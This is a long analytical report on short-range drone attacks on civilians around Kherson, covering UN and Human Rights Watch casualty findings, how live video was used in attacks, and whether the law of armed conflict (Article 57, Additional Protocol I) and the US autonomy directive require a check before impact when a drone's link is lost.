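In and around Kherson, live video often made civilians easier to attack. UN investigators found that Russian drone operators used it to pick out, follow and strike people on foot, on bicycles and in cars. Losing the video makes bystanders less safe only if the operator would have used it to spare them, and these operators attacked civilians they could see.

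### How many civilians short-range drones kill and injure

Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, according to the monthly count by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). That was 19 per cent of the civilian casualties HRMMU verified that month. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reported that July had set a record for these drones. The table adds HRMMU's figures for March and May, with shares calculated from each month's totals.

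| Month in 2026 | Deaths from short-range drones | Injuries | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 66 | 369 | 31% |
| May | 64 | 539 | 30% |
| July | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 19% |

The yearly toll more than doubled, from 226 deaths and 1,528 injuries in 2024 to 580 deaths and 3,295 injuries in 2025, according to UN figures in Censor.NET's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026).

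Much of the drop in casualties between July and October may have been in Kherson. The city alone had 458 casualties from all weapons in July, while the whole region had 111 in October. HRMMU thinks a temporary local cease-fire around Oleshky, a town across the river, may be part of the reason.

HRMMU's *Deadly Drones* (2025) reports 395 deaths and 2,635 injuries from short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. These figures are minimums because HRMMU includes only casualties it can verify. Its staff visited front-line towns, interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical workers and officials, and reviewed open sources. The count covers drones that fly up to about 30 kilometres from the operator, including FPV drones and drones that hover, drop a grenade and fly back. It excludes long-range attack drones.

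Kherson region had 62 per cent of the casualties in government-held territory during that period. The Dnipro is the front line there, and many people still live beside it. *Killzone* (2025), a study by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, puts the remaining population at 20 to 50 per cent of the pre-war level in many settlements along the lower river, where the fighting is generally less intense than elsewhere. Those who stay are mostly older people, people who have trouble moving or can't afford to leave, and those who look after them. People over 60 make up a quarter of Ukraine's population but 34 per cent of the drone casualties whose age HRMMU knows.

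### Casualties in Russian-held territory

Civilians on the Russian side of the front also face drones whose operators can usually see what they are attacking. Eleven per cent of the casualties recorded in *Deadly Drones*, 61 deaths and 282 injuries, were in Russian-occupied territory, most of them in Donetsk region. HRMMU found that drones there attacked cars and buses with no sign of military use, and hit ambulances at least six times. On 8 December 2024, drones attacked two public buses in Horlivka within a few hours of each other.

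HRMMU has little access to occupied territory, so the split in casualties between the two sides doesn't measure how careful each army is. For October 2026 it verified 12 deaths and 18 injuries in occupied territory from all weapons. Russian authorities publicly reported at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries there, and another 59 deaths and 402 injuries inside Russia, but HRMMU could not verify most of these claims. If the Russian figures for occupied territory were correct, that territory would account for about 15 per cent of October's casualties in Ukraine instead of just over 1 per cent.

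### What investigators found around Kherson

In *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had systematically attacked civilians with drones along more than 100 kilometres of the river since July 2024. It classed the attacks as war crimes and the killings as murder, a crime against humanity. Its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (October 2025) extended these findings to more than 300 kilometres across three regions, and added the crime of forcible transfer because the attacks had driven out thousands of people. The Commission's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (2026) mainly concerns power stations and trafficked recruits, so the 2025 papers remain its main work on drones.

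In individual cases, operators used the live video to time and aim attacks on civilians. Some waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier. Others followed buses on their regular routes and dropped munitions through the ventilation window in the roof. A 68-year-old man told HRMMU that he noticed a drone behind his car, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, and that the operator then dropped a shell on him. He survived with injuries.

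Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents at least 45 deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian objects in Kherson between June and December 2024. It describes how a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, for nearly 300 metres as she cycled to an appointment in September 2024, then dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib.

The three organisations differ in how firmly they describe intent. The Commission writes that the footage leaves no doubt that operators meant to hit civilians. In its summary, Human Rights Watch (2025) calls the attacks "apparently deliberate or reckless". HRMMU, the most cautious, concludes that operators at the very least failed to distinguish civilians or check their targets properly, and that some appear to have attacked civilians deliberately.

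### How investigators knew what operators could see

Much of the evidence came from Russian Telegram channels, which posted hundreds of videos from the attacking drones, often with music and mocking captions. For its first paper, the Commission examined more than 300 of these videos and worked out the exact location of 124. It then found and interviewed some of the people in them. One, probably Pavlenko, was a 23-year-old woman whom a drone had chased on her bicycle near Antonivka in September 2024. The channel that posted the video boasted that the drone had "eliminated" her "with precision".

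An operator who follows a cyclist for 300 metres has had time to look at the target. Most of the attacks were in daylight, and some drones dropped a second munition on people already lying wounded. Investigators found no soldiers or military equipment at the places they examined. Crews had also watched the area by drone for long periods, which gave them a chance to learn who lived there. Further evidence came from captions that labelled any vehicle in a "red zone" a legitimate target.

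Human Rights Watch used similar methods. According to EA WorldView, its researchers interviewed 59 people, including 36 survivors and witnesses, and analysed 83 videos. In eight cases they matched a video to witness accounts and concluded the operator knew what the target was. Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch said the cameras left little doubt about the operators' intent (JURIST, *Russia drone attacks against civilians violate international law, rights group says*, 2025).

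A posted video may be sharper than what the pilot saw, because a drone that returns to its crew can bring back a better recording than the one it transmitted. But when an FPV drone destroys itself, the published video has normally come over the video link, so it shows roughly what the operator's equipment received. Crews also chose which videos to post and presumably preferred clear footage of successful hits, so the collection can't show what share of all attacks were on visible civilians. A clear video can still show what the operator had in view during that attack.

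Some attacks may have been mistakes, because HRMMU saw footage of armed or uniformed people using unmarked vehicles in government-held parts of Kherson region. A mistake is much less plausible when the target was a marked ambulance, an elderly man with his hands up or a pedestrian carrying a shopping bag.

About two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by drones were men, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. HRMMU suggests operators may assume that men are soldiers. Men may also be hit more often because they spend more time outdoors or driving, which is when drones hit most of their victims, while shells and bombs also hit people at home. It is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes without figures for who was outdoors.

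Most of the early Kherson attacks used modified commercial drones that hover and drop explosives. Their operators could watch a target for much longer than an FPV pilot can during a dive, and they still attacked. According to the Commission, by 2025 witnesses and officials more often reported one-way drones, particularly the VT-40 quadcopter and the fixed-wing Molniya.

Russia does not recognise the Commission and did not answer 35 written requests for access, information and meetings. Russian authorities have accused Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones in the occupied part of Kherson region. The Commission tried to investigate, but the residents it could interview safely had left the area and had not seen such attacks. It drew no conclusion. HRMMU could not verify who ran the Telegram channels or whether the threats were official Russian policy, but the Commission linked the channels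 to particular units.

### Crews that turn away

Restraint is much harder to document than attacks. The UN and Human Rights Watch investigators looked for people harmed by drones, so their reports can't show how often an operator saw a civilian and called off the attack. HRMMU spoke to residents who had trusted that operators would leave them alone because they were unarmed and doing ordinary things. They may have believed this because earlier drones had passed them by, or simply because they expected soldiers to behave decently.

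On the Ukrainian side, Jajcay's strict rule for counting successes suggests that his crew cared about correct identification, but his figures don't include how many attacks the crew abandoned because a civilian came into view. HRMMU could not review footage from Ukrainian drones in occupied territory or Russia because nobody had made it public.

An aborted strike normally leaves no casualty, crater or hospital record. The person on the ground may never have noticed the drone, or may have assumed that its pilot was looking for someone else. An FPV drone that the pilot puts down in a field looks much like one brought down by jamming. The crew may keep a recording, but footage of an aborted strike is less likely to reach Telegram than footage of a burning truck. An army could also publish a few examples of mercy to improve its reputation, and those would be weak evidence of its usual conduct.

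The UN count includes the harm that operators caused but not the harm they avoided, so it can't be used to calculate how often the final look saves someone. Suppose one crew sees civilians near its target on ten approaches and breaks off nine, while another crew sees civilians once and attacks. Investigators would find one strike by each crew, although the first used its video to avoid nine attacks.

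The Oleshky cease-fire offers some indirect evidence that crews did not need better cameras to stop hitting civilians. While it lasted, HRMMU documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the Kherson region, though mines continued to kill or injure people. But a cease-fire is meant to stop attacks on soldiers too, so it can't show whether crews would spare civilians while continuing to fight.

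### When a picture helps and when it makes things worse

Live video can help an operator avoid civilians or target them, depending on what the operator wants to do. If a woman with a pram walks up to a military truck, the operator can use the picture to steer away while there is still time, or to aim at her.

Many operators probably fall between these two. A tired pilot may assume that any car near the front is military, or feel pressure to produce a hit. The effect of the video then depends on what commanders expect. It can protect civilians if the pilot must wait until someone has identified the car, but not if the order is to hit anything that moves. HRMMU recommends training in the law, target checks and reviews after attacks, none of which a camera alone provides.

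Jamming may keep a careful pilot from noticing a bystander, but it may also protect civilians by stopping a hostile pilot from chasing a cyclist. Automatic lock-on removes that protection. If a crew deliberately locks onto a civilian car, jamming the link afterwards may not save the people inside, and restoring the final look would help them only if the operator changed his mind.

UN Geneva (2025) reported in February that cameras should in theory help operators tell military targets from civilian ones, but that HRMMU's findings suggested otherwise. The findings are strong evidence that a camera alone does not protect civilians. They are weaker evidence about whether the final look helps crews that follow the law to spare civilians, because investigators have no comparable record of the attacks such crews called off.

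### Recordings as evidence

Investigators can also use live video after an attack to learn what the operator saw. HRMMU verified 3,030 casualties but reviewed and located only a little over 100 Russian FPV videos. Interviews, visits and medical evidence can show that a drone injured someone, but they are much less useful for establishing what was on the pilot's screen.

Videos and posts also helped investigators connect attacks to units. The Telegram channels named formations responsible for many of the attacks, and the Commission confirmed that those formations were operating in Kherson. It later identified individual operators and traced their units to the "Dnepr" Group of Forces. It also found that publishing videos of civilians being killed or injured was itself the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity.

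A one-way drone destroys itself in the attack, so its video typically stops just before impact. The Commission describes two such videos, both of attacks on wind turbines. With a good link, the recording still covers almost the whole approach. If the link fails at lock-on, the operator's recording ends then, which in the earlier example was 15 seconds before impact.

Suppose a drone kills a pedestrian beside a truck, and the crew says the road was empty at lock-on. A recording that ends at lock-on could disprove this if the pedestrian was already standing there. If the road looks empty, the recording supports the crew but can't show when the pedestrian arrived or whether the tracker switched to a different vehicle. Without a recording, investigators have only the crew's account and whatever witnesses noticed.

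If the drone never had a link, its camera's view survives only if its onboard computer or memory card does. An observer drone may have filmed the strike from above, and the Commission saw videos of burning houses recorded by such drones, but this footage does not show what the attacking drone's software had recognised. Investigators would have to look for intent in the orders, the choice of area and the types of object that developers had trained the software to attack.

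The type of drone has also become less useful as evidence. In 2025 the Commission noted that every type used in the attacks it investigated, including the Molniya, had a live-streaming camera. Some Molniyas have since flown without an antenna, and piloted ones can lose their video in the dive, so investigators can no longer tell from a Molniya's wreckage that somebody was watching. They also need to find out which version it was and whether its link was working.

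### Piloted and automatic strikes in the casualty figures

HRMMU's figures do not separate strikes that an operator steered to impact from those that software guided at the end. HRMMU notes that most short-range drones have live video but some follow preprogrammed routes without a camera, and it counts both. The Commission treats the Molniya as a short-range drone. If HRMMU does the same, its July 2026 figure includes both the three people who died at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station and people whom pilots watched until impact.

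Strikes steered by a pilot would be difficult to separate from those steered by a tracker. A survivor usually can't tell which was steering. Wreckage may reveal a guidance module, but not whether the pilot had switched it on or still had video. An investigator would need the drone's log or the operator's recording, which the attacking army normally controls.

The rise in casualties therefore can't show whether lock-on has made drones more dangerous to civilians. Drone casualties more than doubled in 2025, as guidance modules became cheap, but both armies were also flying far more drones, and over longer distances. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, as October's figures from Kherson show. Even with a count of automatic strikes, researchers would also need the number of flights and a record of how many civilians were near the target when the operator last had a picture.

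## Does the law of armed conflict require a check just before impact?

No treaty requires an attacker to watch a target until the weapon hits it. Whether a crew may attack when it expects to lose video before impact depends mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that binds both Russia and Ukraine. The article sets out precautions in attack, the steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. On a narrow reading, a crew that checked its target properly before lock-on has no further duty after it loses video, while a wider reading requires a crew that expects this loss to do more before it attacks, and sometimes not to attack at all.

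The difference matters only for crews trying to hit military targets, because an operator who deliberately attacks a civilian cyclist in Kherson commits a crime whether or not the link is working.

### What Article 57 requires

Quéguiner (2006) goes through the article's duties one by one in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. He was then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) but wrote in his own name. The table paraphrases the duties that bear on the final look.

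| Provision | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | Everyone conducting military operations |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Those who plan or decide on the attack |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians | Those who plan or decide on the attack |
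| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Those who plan or decide on the attack |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | Nobody named |

An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The rule of proportionality allows some harm to civilians, weighed against that advantage. An attack can pass that test and still break Article 57 if the attacker could feasibly have reduced the harm and didn't.

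Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must act, so Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty of every member of the armed forces who learns something during an attack that the planners did not know. He gives the example of a tank driver ordered to fire at a bridge who sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under it. The driver must at least hold fire until the civilians can leave or superiors confirm the order. In a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker likewise argued that the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level, but the speaker saw no reason to read the Protocol that way.

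In an FPV team, a commander asks for the strike and the pilot makes the last decision by locking on, so both have duties. The pilot's duties may continue after lock-on. Quéguiner recounts a NATO briefing in April 1999 about a pilot who had already launched a guided weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby. He steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded harmlessly. An FPV pilot who still has a link and sees a family beside the target truck is in much the same position.

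### What counts as feasible

The Protocol does not define "feasible". Later treaties on particular weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (International Law Association study group, 2017) adopted this definition and noted that Britain, France and Spain had used similar words in their declarations on the Protocol. Britain's declaration at signing stressed whatever was relevant to the success of military operations. Quéguiner writes that this wording seemed to let armies put their own interests first. Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the Protocol.

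Lawyers judge feasibility by what the attacker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, not by how the attack turned out. The British military manual lists factors for commanders to consider, including the urgency of the attack, the weapons available, the weather, how close civilians are and the risk to their own troops. Even so, the ICRC's online casebook calls the meaning of "feasible" controversial in many cases.

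One of the study group's examples is close to a drone crew's situation. A commander with live drone video can keep checking the target up to the decision to attack and even during the attack, which would not be feasible for a commander without such video. An FPV pilot whose video fails at lock-on moves from the first commander's position to the second's.

The study group also limited this excuse by saying that an attack must not take place if the attacker lacks the means to establish that the target is military. A lost link can therefore excuse a crew from watching the final approach only if the crew had already established what it was attacking.

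### The case for a narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the duty to cancel arises only when a problem "becomes apparent" to someone on the attacking side. If the pilot's screen is blank and no one else is watching, no one on that side sees a child run up to the truck, so the duty never arises. The crew also hasn't failed to do anything feasible, because jamming made it impossible to keep watching.

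Military practice supports the view that the law does not require a check just before impact. Armies have always used weapons that nobody can call back. An artillery shell can be in the air for most of a minute, so 15 seconds without a human view is short by comparison. With a fire-and-forget missile, a soldier locks on before launch and can take cover while the missile guides itself. No treaty bans either weapon, and both are standard equipment.

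Military manuals are equally permissive about accuracy. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict – in the Dark*, quotes a Canadian manual that allows attacks with unguided bombs if they comply with the other rules, and Australian and German manuals that impose no general duty to use guided weapons. The British manual contrasts an artillery commander, who draws up target lists from a distance and has more time, with a tank commander, who has the enemy in his sights and can verify the target more easily. It treats both as ordinary ways of fighting.

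But the comparison with artillery has a weakness. A shell lands at or near a place that somebody chose, and that person could have asked beforehand who lived there. A locked-on drone follows its target, so it may explode somewhere nobody considered. In the earlier example of a car driving away at 50 kilometres an hour, the drone hit it 357 metres further down the road.

A fire-and-forget missile also follows a moving target, but it flies much faster. If a missile were launched from the same distance at a hypothetical speed of 150 metres a second, the car would travel only about 51 metres before being hit. The soldier who fired it would have seen most of the ground where it could explode. These missiles are lawful, so the law accepts some unsupervised flight, but that doesn't settle how much is acceptable for a slow drone over a road that people use.

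The argument from "becomes apparent" is also less convincing when the attacker chose not to see. A pilot whose video is jammed loses it involuntarily, whereas the planners of an attack using a Molniya with no antenna decided before launch to do without it. If Article 57(2)(b) were the only relevant rule, an army could avoid the duty to cancel attacks by removing the receivers from its drones. Quéguiner writes that the tank driver in his example may not carry on in "wilful blindness". That driver had seen the civilians, but it would be odd if the law forbade ignoring civilians and did not regulate a decision to attack without being able to see them.

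Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, defends a different narrow reading. He argues that Article 57 requires an attacker to complete a certain analysis but does not require a human to do it, and that software might one day do it as well as people, or better. The ICRC disagrees. Jensen quotes its position that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make judgements that depend on context, and that any software they use must leave them able to do so.

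Even if Jensen is right, his argument doesn't cover the trackers now on most guided drones. They don't check whether a truck is still a lawful target, and the pilot can't check once the screen goes blank.

### The case for a wider reading

The wider reading relies more on the duties that apply before an attack than on the duty to cancel one. An attacker who knows the last look will probably fail must account for that when verifying the target and choosing the weapon.

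Much of the support for this comes from Quéguiner, who writes that attackers must check again if time has passed between the decision and the attack, in case the target has changed. They must also learn about the target's surroundings, because otherwise they can't estimate the harm to civilians. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, attackers who are in doubt must get more information before they attack. They should also identify targets "in good time", which is easier for a crew that can predict when it will lose the picture.

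A second look can itself be a precaution. In April 1999 NATO planners began to doubt whether a convoy they were bombing in Yugoslavia was military. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When its pilot reported both military and civilian vehicles, they called the attacks off. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners could still be liable for not questioning the target before the first bombs fell.

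The choice of tactics includes when and from where to attack. Allied bombers in the Second World War attacked factories in occupied countries on days when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots attacked urban bridges lengthwise, so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river instead of on houses. A drone crew can likewise wait until a truck has left a village, or fly the drone in over an empty field so that it comes down there if it loses its lock.

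Blank considers the related question of how an army should apply the law after an enemy has shut down its satellites, communications and guided weapons. She argues that the army's duties remain the same, but how it carries them out depends on the tools it has left. If surveillance drones can't verify a target, the commander must still take whatever steps are feasible to verify it. She also recommends collecting information before the fighting about where civilians live and how they move, for use when live surveillance fails.

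She sees two risks. If soldiers believe that the law demands satellites and precision weapons, they may stop following it when those are gone. Or lawyers may lower the standard so far that it no longer protects anyone. The narrow reading could lead to the second outcome if crews treat every lost link as the end of their responsibility.

Blank has in mind an advanced army that suddenly loses equipment it had come to rely on. An FPV crew at the front usually knows roughly when and where its link will fail, so it is more reasonable to expect the crew to prepare. Blank also asks what happens when jamming cuts an autonomous weapon's connection to a person after launch, but she doesn't answer the question.

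The people who design and buy drones can also foresee jamming. Maxime Nijs of Ghent University suggests in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026) that constant care may require armies to take all feasible measures to make their weapons withstand known interference. Lock-on partly meets that demand, since a drone that can finish its attack is less likely to crash somewhere at random. But it does not restore the pilot's ability to stop the drone.

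The wider reading can't require a crew to hold fire wherever a civilian might conceivably appear, because that would rule out most attacks near the front, and the rule of proportionality allows some risk to civilians. Crews also often have little time, and Quéguiner accepts quicker procedures for targets that appear suddenly, as long as they leave room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's finding that US forces in Iraq in 2003 estimated civilian harm fairly well for planned targets but often badly for sudden ones.

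The narrow reading of Article 57 is probably right that nobody breaches the duty to cancel by failing to react to something they could not see. The wider reading is right that the attacker's earlier duties cover an expected loss of sight, because those duties depend on what an attacker can foresee. A crew may therefore have done nothing wrong if it loses its video feed without warning, but if it planned on losing the feed, it has to show how it compensated for the loss.

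### A tank, a van and a car heading for town

Suppose a tank is parked in a village after the residents have left. The tank is plainly a military target, destroying it would give the attacker a large military advantage, and few civilians, if any, are nearby. On the narrow reading, the crew may lock on and accept losing the link.

Under the wider reading, it also matters how the crew knows that the village is empty. Many people still live in front-line settlements along the lower Dnipro, and those who stay after a warning keep their legal protection. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel's justice minister reportedly said that anyone still in the south could be considered a Hezbollah supporter, a position Quéguiner calls legally untenable. If a recent flight over the village shows nobody there, the strike is lawful under either reading.

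A van on a road that civilians still use is a much harder case. It may well be military, since Bendett and Kirichenko report in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) that Russian troops have carried out assaults in civilian cars. But that doesn't show that this particular van carries soldiers. The Protocol requires that a target be presumed civilian in case of doubt, and Quéguiner regards bombing on mere suspicion as a violation. A pilot who locks on only because the van is near the front breaks the law on both readings, even with a perfect video link.

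Now suppose a reconnaissance drone has watched soldiers load ammunition into the van, which is parked at the roadside. The target is lawful, and the remaining danger is to other traffic. A car driving past at 50 kilometres an hour is within the 14-metre radius of the warhead from the earlier example for about two seconds. If one car passes every two minutes, the chance that a car is within that radius at impact is about 1 in 60. If one passes every ten seconds, the chance is about 1 in 5.

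The crew can make this estimate before lock-on without seeing the last seconds. On the narrow reading, the crew then weighs the risk against the value of the ammunition and may attack if the expected harm is not excessive. On the wider reading, the crew must also consider whether it could reduce the risk by waiting for a quieter hour or using a weapon that lets someone watch the road. If a short delay would reduce the chance from 1 in 5 to 1 in 60 and the van is likely to stay, the wider reading requires the crew to wait. The narrow reading almost certainly leads to the same result, because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to minimise harm even when it would not be excessive.

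In the last case, a pilot locks onto a military car on an open road, the link fails, and the car drives into a town before the drone reaches it. If the link had held, the pilot would have had to break off the attack as soon as the likely harm became excessive. But the narrow reading appears to excuse the strike, because nobody on the attacking side saw the car enter the town.

The law of armed conflict often doesn't require a check just before impact. The legal test is what harm an attacker could have expected. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the standard of a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information, which includes maps. If the road leads straight into a town 300 metres ahead and the drone needs 357 metres to catch the car, the attacker should expect an impact among houses. Locking on would then be lawful only if the car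 were valuable enough to justify the harm likely in the town.

The readings differ most when the car does something less predictable, such as turning off a main road into a village. On the narrow reading, a crew that reasonably expected the car to keep going made an honest mistake. On the wider reading, it also matters how far the crew let the drone chase a car the crew could not see. If the drone locks on at 1,000 metres, it could hit the car 2 kilometres down the road. The car could pass more side roads over that distance, and the crew has less excuse for ignoring them.

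If the tracker switches from the military car to a family's car beside it, the crew may still have acted lawfully. Quéguiner distinguishes negligence, which makes a state responsible, from a mistake or failure that happens despite all feasible precautions. He discusses a report on NATO's 1999 bombing, written for the tribunal's prosecutor, which cautioned that a few failures don't prove the precautions inadequate. He adds that an army must change its methods if failures are repeated. An army that records where its trackers go wrong, or could easily do so, therefore can't keep treating each error as an unavoidable accident.

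### Does last year's view become this year's standard?

A brigade does not break the law by switching from fibre-optic drones, whose pilots can usually watch until impact, to radio drones with lock-on. States don't have to buy the most precise weapons available, even if they can afford them, and the International Law Association's study group found no general duty to use the most precise weapon in every situation.

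However, the brigade must consider the weapons it still has in store. Quéguiner argues that an army must use its more precise weapons once it has them and their use is practically possible. The study group reaches nearly the same conclusion, that an army must use a guided weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians compared with another weapon. Both were writing about accuracy, but the reasoning also applies to a drone that lets its pilot see the target and stop the attack. If a fibre-optic drone is ready, can reach the van and would let the pilot wait for a gap in the traffic, the brigade needs a good reason to send a drone that will probably lose its picture instead.

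The crew may have a reason not to use a fibre-optic drone. The cable might snag on the trees between the crew and the van, or the van might be out of range. The brigade might have only three fibre-optic drones left, and the study group accepts that a commander may save scarce weapons for when they will be more useful, for military or humanitarian reasons. Keeping the three for roads with civilian traffic and using lock-on against tanks in empty villages would apply the rule sensibly.

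Money is a more disputed reason for skipping a precaution. The US military's 2015 manual treats financial cost as a factor that can make a precaution infeasible. The study group rejects this and accepts the American lawyer Michael Schmitt's view that an army must use equipment it has already bought and supplied to its troops if doing so makes military sense and would reduce harm to civilians. A crew with a fibre-optic drone beside it therefore couldn't justify leaving it unused because the cable costs an extra $500 or so. The crew could make that argument under the US manual, but it would be weak if there were a 1 in 5 chance of hitting a passing car.

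Cheap alternatives such as observer drones therefore increase what the law can require in practice, even though its wording stays the same. When only a few units had observer drones, many crews could truthfully say that nobody was available to watch the road, but a crew that already has one overhead can't. If the navigator sees people around the truck on the observer drone's video before lock-on, the pilot has to take them into account even if the FPV camera is too poor to show them.

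After lock-on, the navigator may see a problem but be unable to act on it. Suppose the observer drone shows a school bus pulling up beside the truck while the attacking drone is out of contact. Although the danger is now apparent, the law doesn't require the crew to cancel an attack they can't stop. Whether they broke the law depends on their earlier decision to use a drone that would stop responding near a road where buses run.

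Lock-on can also be the better precaution. If the only real alternative is artillery, whose shells may scatter over half a village, a drone that hits the chosen truck will usually endanger fewer people. By the study group's reasoning, the attacker could then have to use lock-on.

Blank warns against confusing what armies choose to do with what the law requires. After two decades of fighting insurgents with constant surveillance, some American commanders came to believe that the law required the strict limits their government had set as policy. The public came to expect wars without civilian deaths. An army that used to advertise its pilots' clear view of every target will find it hard to explain why they no longer have one. That is a problem for its reputation, but losing a capability it cannot feasibly replace does not in itself violate the law.

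### Who answers for a drone that jamming sends off course?

Jamming can kill civilians too. Nijs describes a case where a state launches satellite-guided drones at an enemy headquarters. The defender jams the satellite signals, and a drone goes off course and hits an apartment building.

In his view, neither side directed an attack at civilians, because the attacker aimed at a headquarters and the defender aimed its jamming at the drones. But he considers the jamming an "attack" in the legal sense, because the term covers acts of violence in defence as well as offence, and the defender could foresee that some drones would crash. The defender must therefore also take the precautions in Article 57. If the drones are likely to fall on homes and the defender could feasibly shoot them down with less danger to civilians, it has to consider doing so.

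The British lawyer William Boothby takes a different view, comparing interference with incoming weapons to parrying a blow. He argues that it is not an attack because the defender deflects the enemy's violence without choosing where it lands. Nijs replies that an operation can be an attack without control over the point of impact, as long as physical harm is foreseeable. His argument is persuasive for a jammer that covers a city, where somebody can work out in advance where drones are likely to fall. It is demanding when applied to a soldier who switches on a portable jammer as an FPV drone dives at him, but he has to do only what is feasible, which is very little in three seconds.

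Even if Boothby is right, the defender has other duties. The duty of constant care applies to all military operations, not only to attacks. Article 58 of the Protocol also requires each side to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, as the Swedish humanitarian organisation Diakonia explains. This includes avoiding, where feasible, the placement of military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

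Nijs also argues that the attacker need not count the people whom a diverted drone may kill, because that harm results from the defender's own attack, much like harm from falling debris when a defender shoots down a drone. But an attacker that knows about the jamming has to assume that fewer drones will reach their targets. That lowers the expected military advantage, and so the amount of civilian harm that the attack could justify.

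This reasoning does not carry over to a drone that has locked on, because jamming the pilot's link doesn't divert it. If the drone kills someone beside the truck, the attacker's own warhead has killed them at the attacker's own target, so the attacker has to count that person in the estimate of expected harm. It is also harder to call the jamming an attack, because the drone would have hit the truck anyway and the jamming only removed the chance that the pilot would change its course.

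Blank argues that each side's duties are independent of what the other side does, so a defender's jamming does not excuse the attacker, even for a death that a pilot with a working link would have prevented. The Protocol applies this principle even to serious abuses. A defender may not use civilians as shields, but under Article 51(8) an attacker who faces human shields must still take the precautions in Article 57. If that violation does not release the attacker from those precautions, jamming an incoming drone, which is normally lawful, can hardly do so. If Russian soldiers park a truck with a jammer beside a bus stop, they may well be violating Article 58, but a Ukrainian pilot who locks onto the truck must still take into account the people waiting for the bus.

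## What do rules on autonomous weapons say about a lost link?

Two texts deal directly with weapons that find or follow targets on their own: a US military directive and a set of principles that states agreed at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026. Neither requires anyone to look at the target just before impact. Their rules depend mainly on who chose the target. Both texts treat a drone that loses its link after lock-on much like an ordinary guided missile, and apply stricter rules to a drone that picks its own target.

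### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It applies only to the American military, so it doesn't bind a Ukrainian crew that flies an American drone such as the Hornet. But its two main categories fit the strikes in this war well.

The 2012 definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts fire-and-forget missiles and munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous only if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will have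 only the chosen target in view when it switches on. Sari (2026), in a legal paper on target selection, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software can't fill that role.

An FPV drone whose pilot locks onto a truck is therefore semi-autonomous, even if the link then fails. But a system that shifts the pilot's mark onto the nearest vehicle it recognises might not meet the condition on homing munitions, because on a busy road the crew can't be confident which vehicle that will be.

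The 2012 version also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and engage a target after losing communications unless an authorised operator had already selected it. This rule allowed a drone to fly on to a truck it had already locked on to, but not to accept any truck it found after losing the first one behind smoke.

The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia would count as autonomous, since its software reportedly chose the target. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but senior officials have to approve most of them before development and again before fielding.

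The 2023 version requires testing to show that a weapon will complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator, and a drone without a link can only break off. For a drone chasing a car 2 kilometres down a road, developers could comply by fitting a timer or setting a boundary on the onboard map. That would limit the time between the pilot's last look and impact, but the pilot would not be required to look again.

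The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems also has no separate rule about bystanders in the seconds between the loss of the link and impact. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published by the Pentagon's news service, says commanders and operators must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. The general law on precautions therefore applies.

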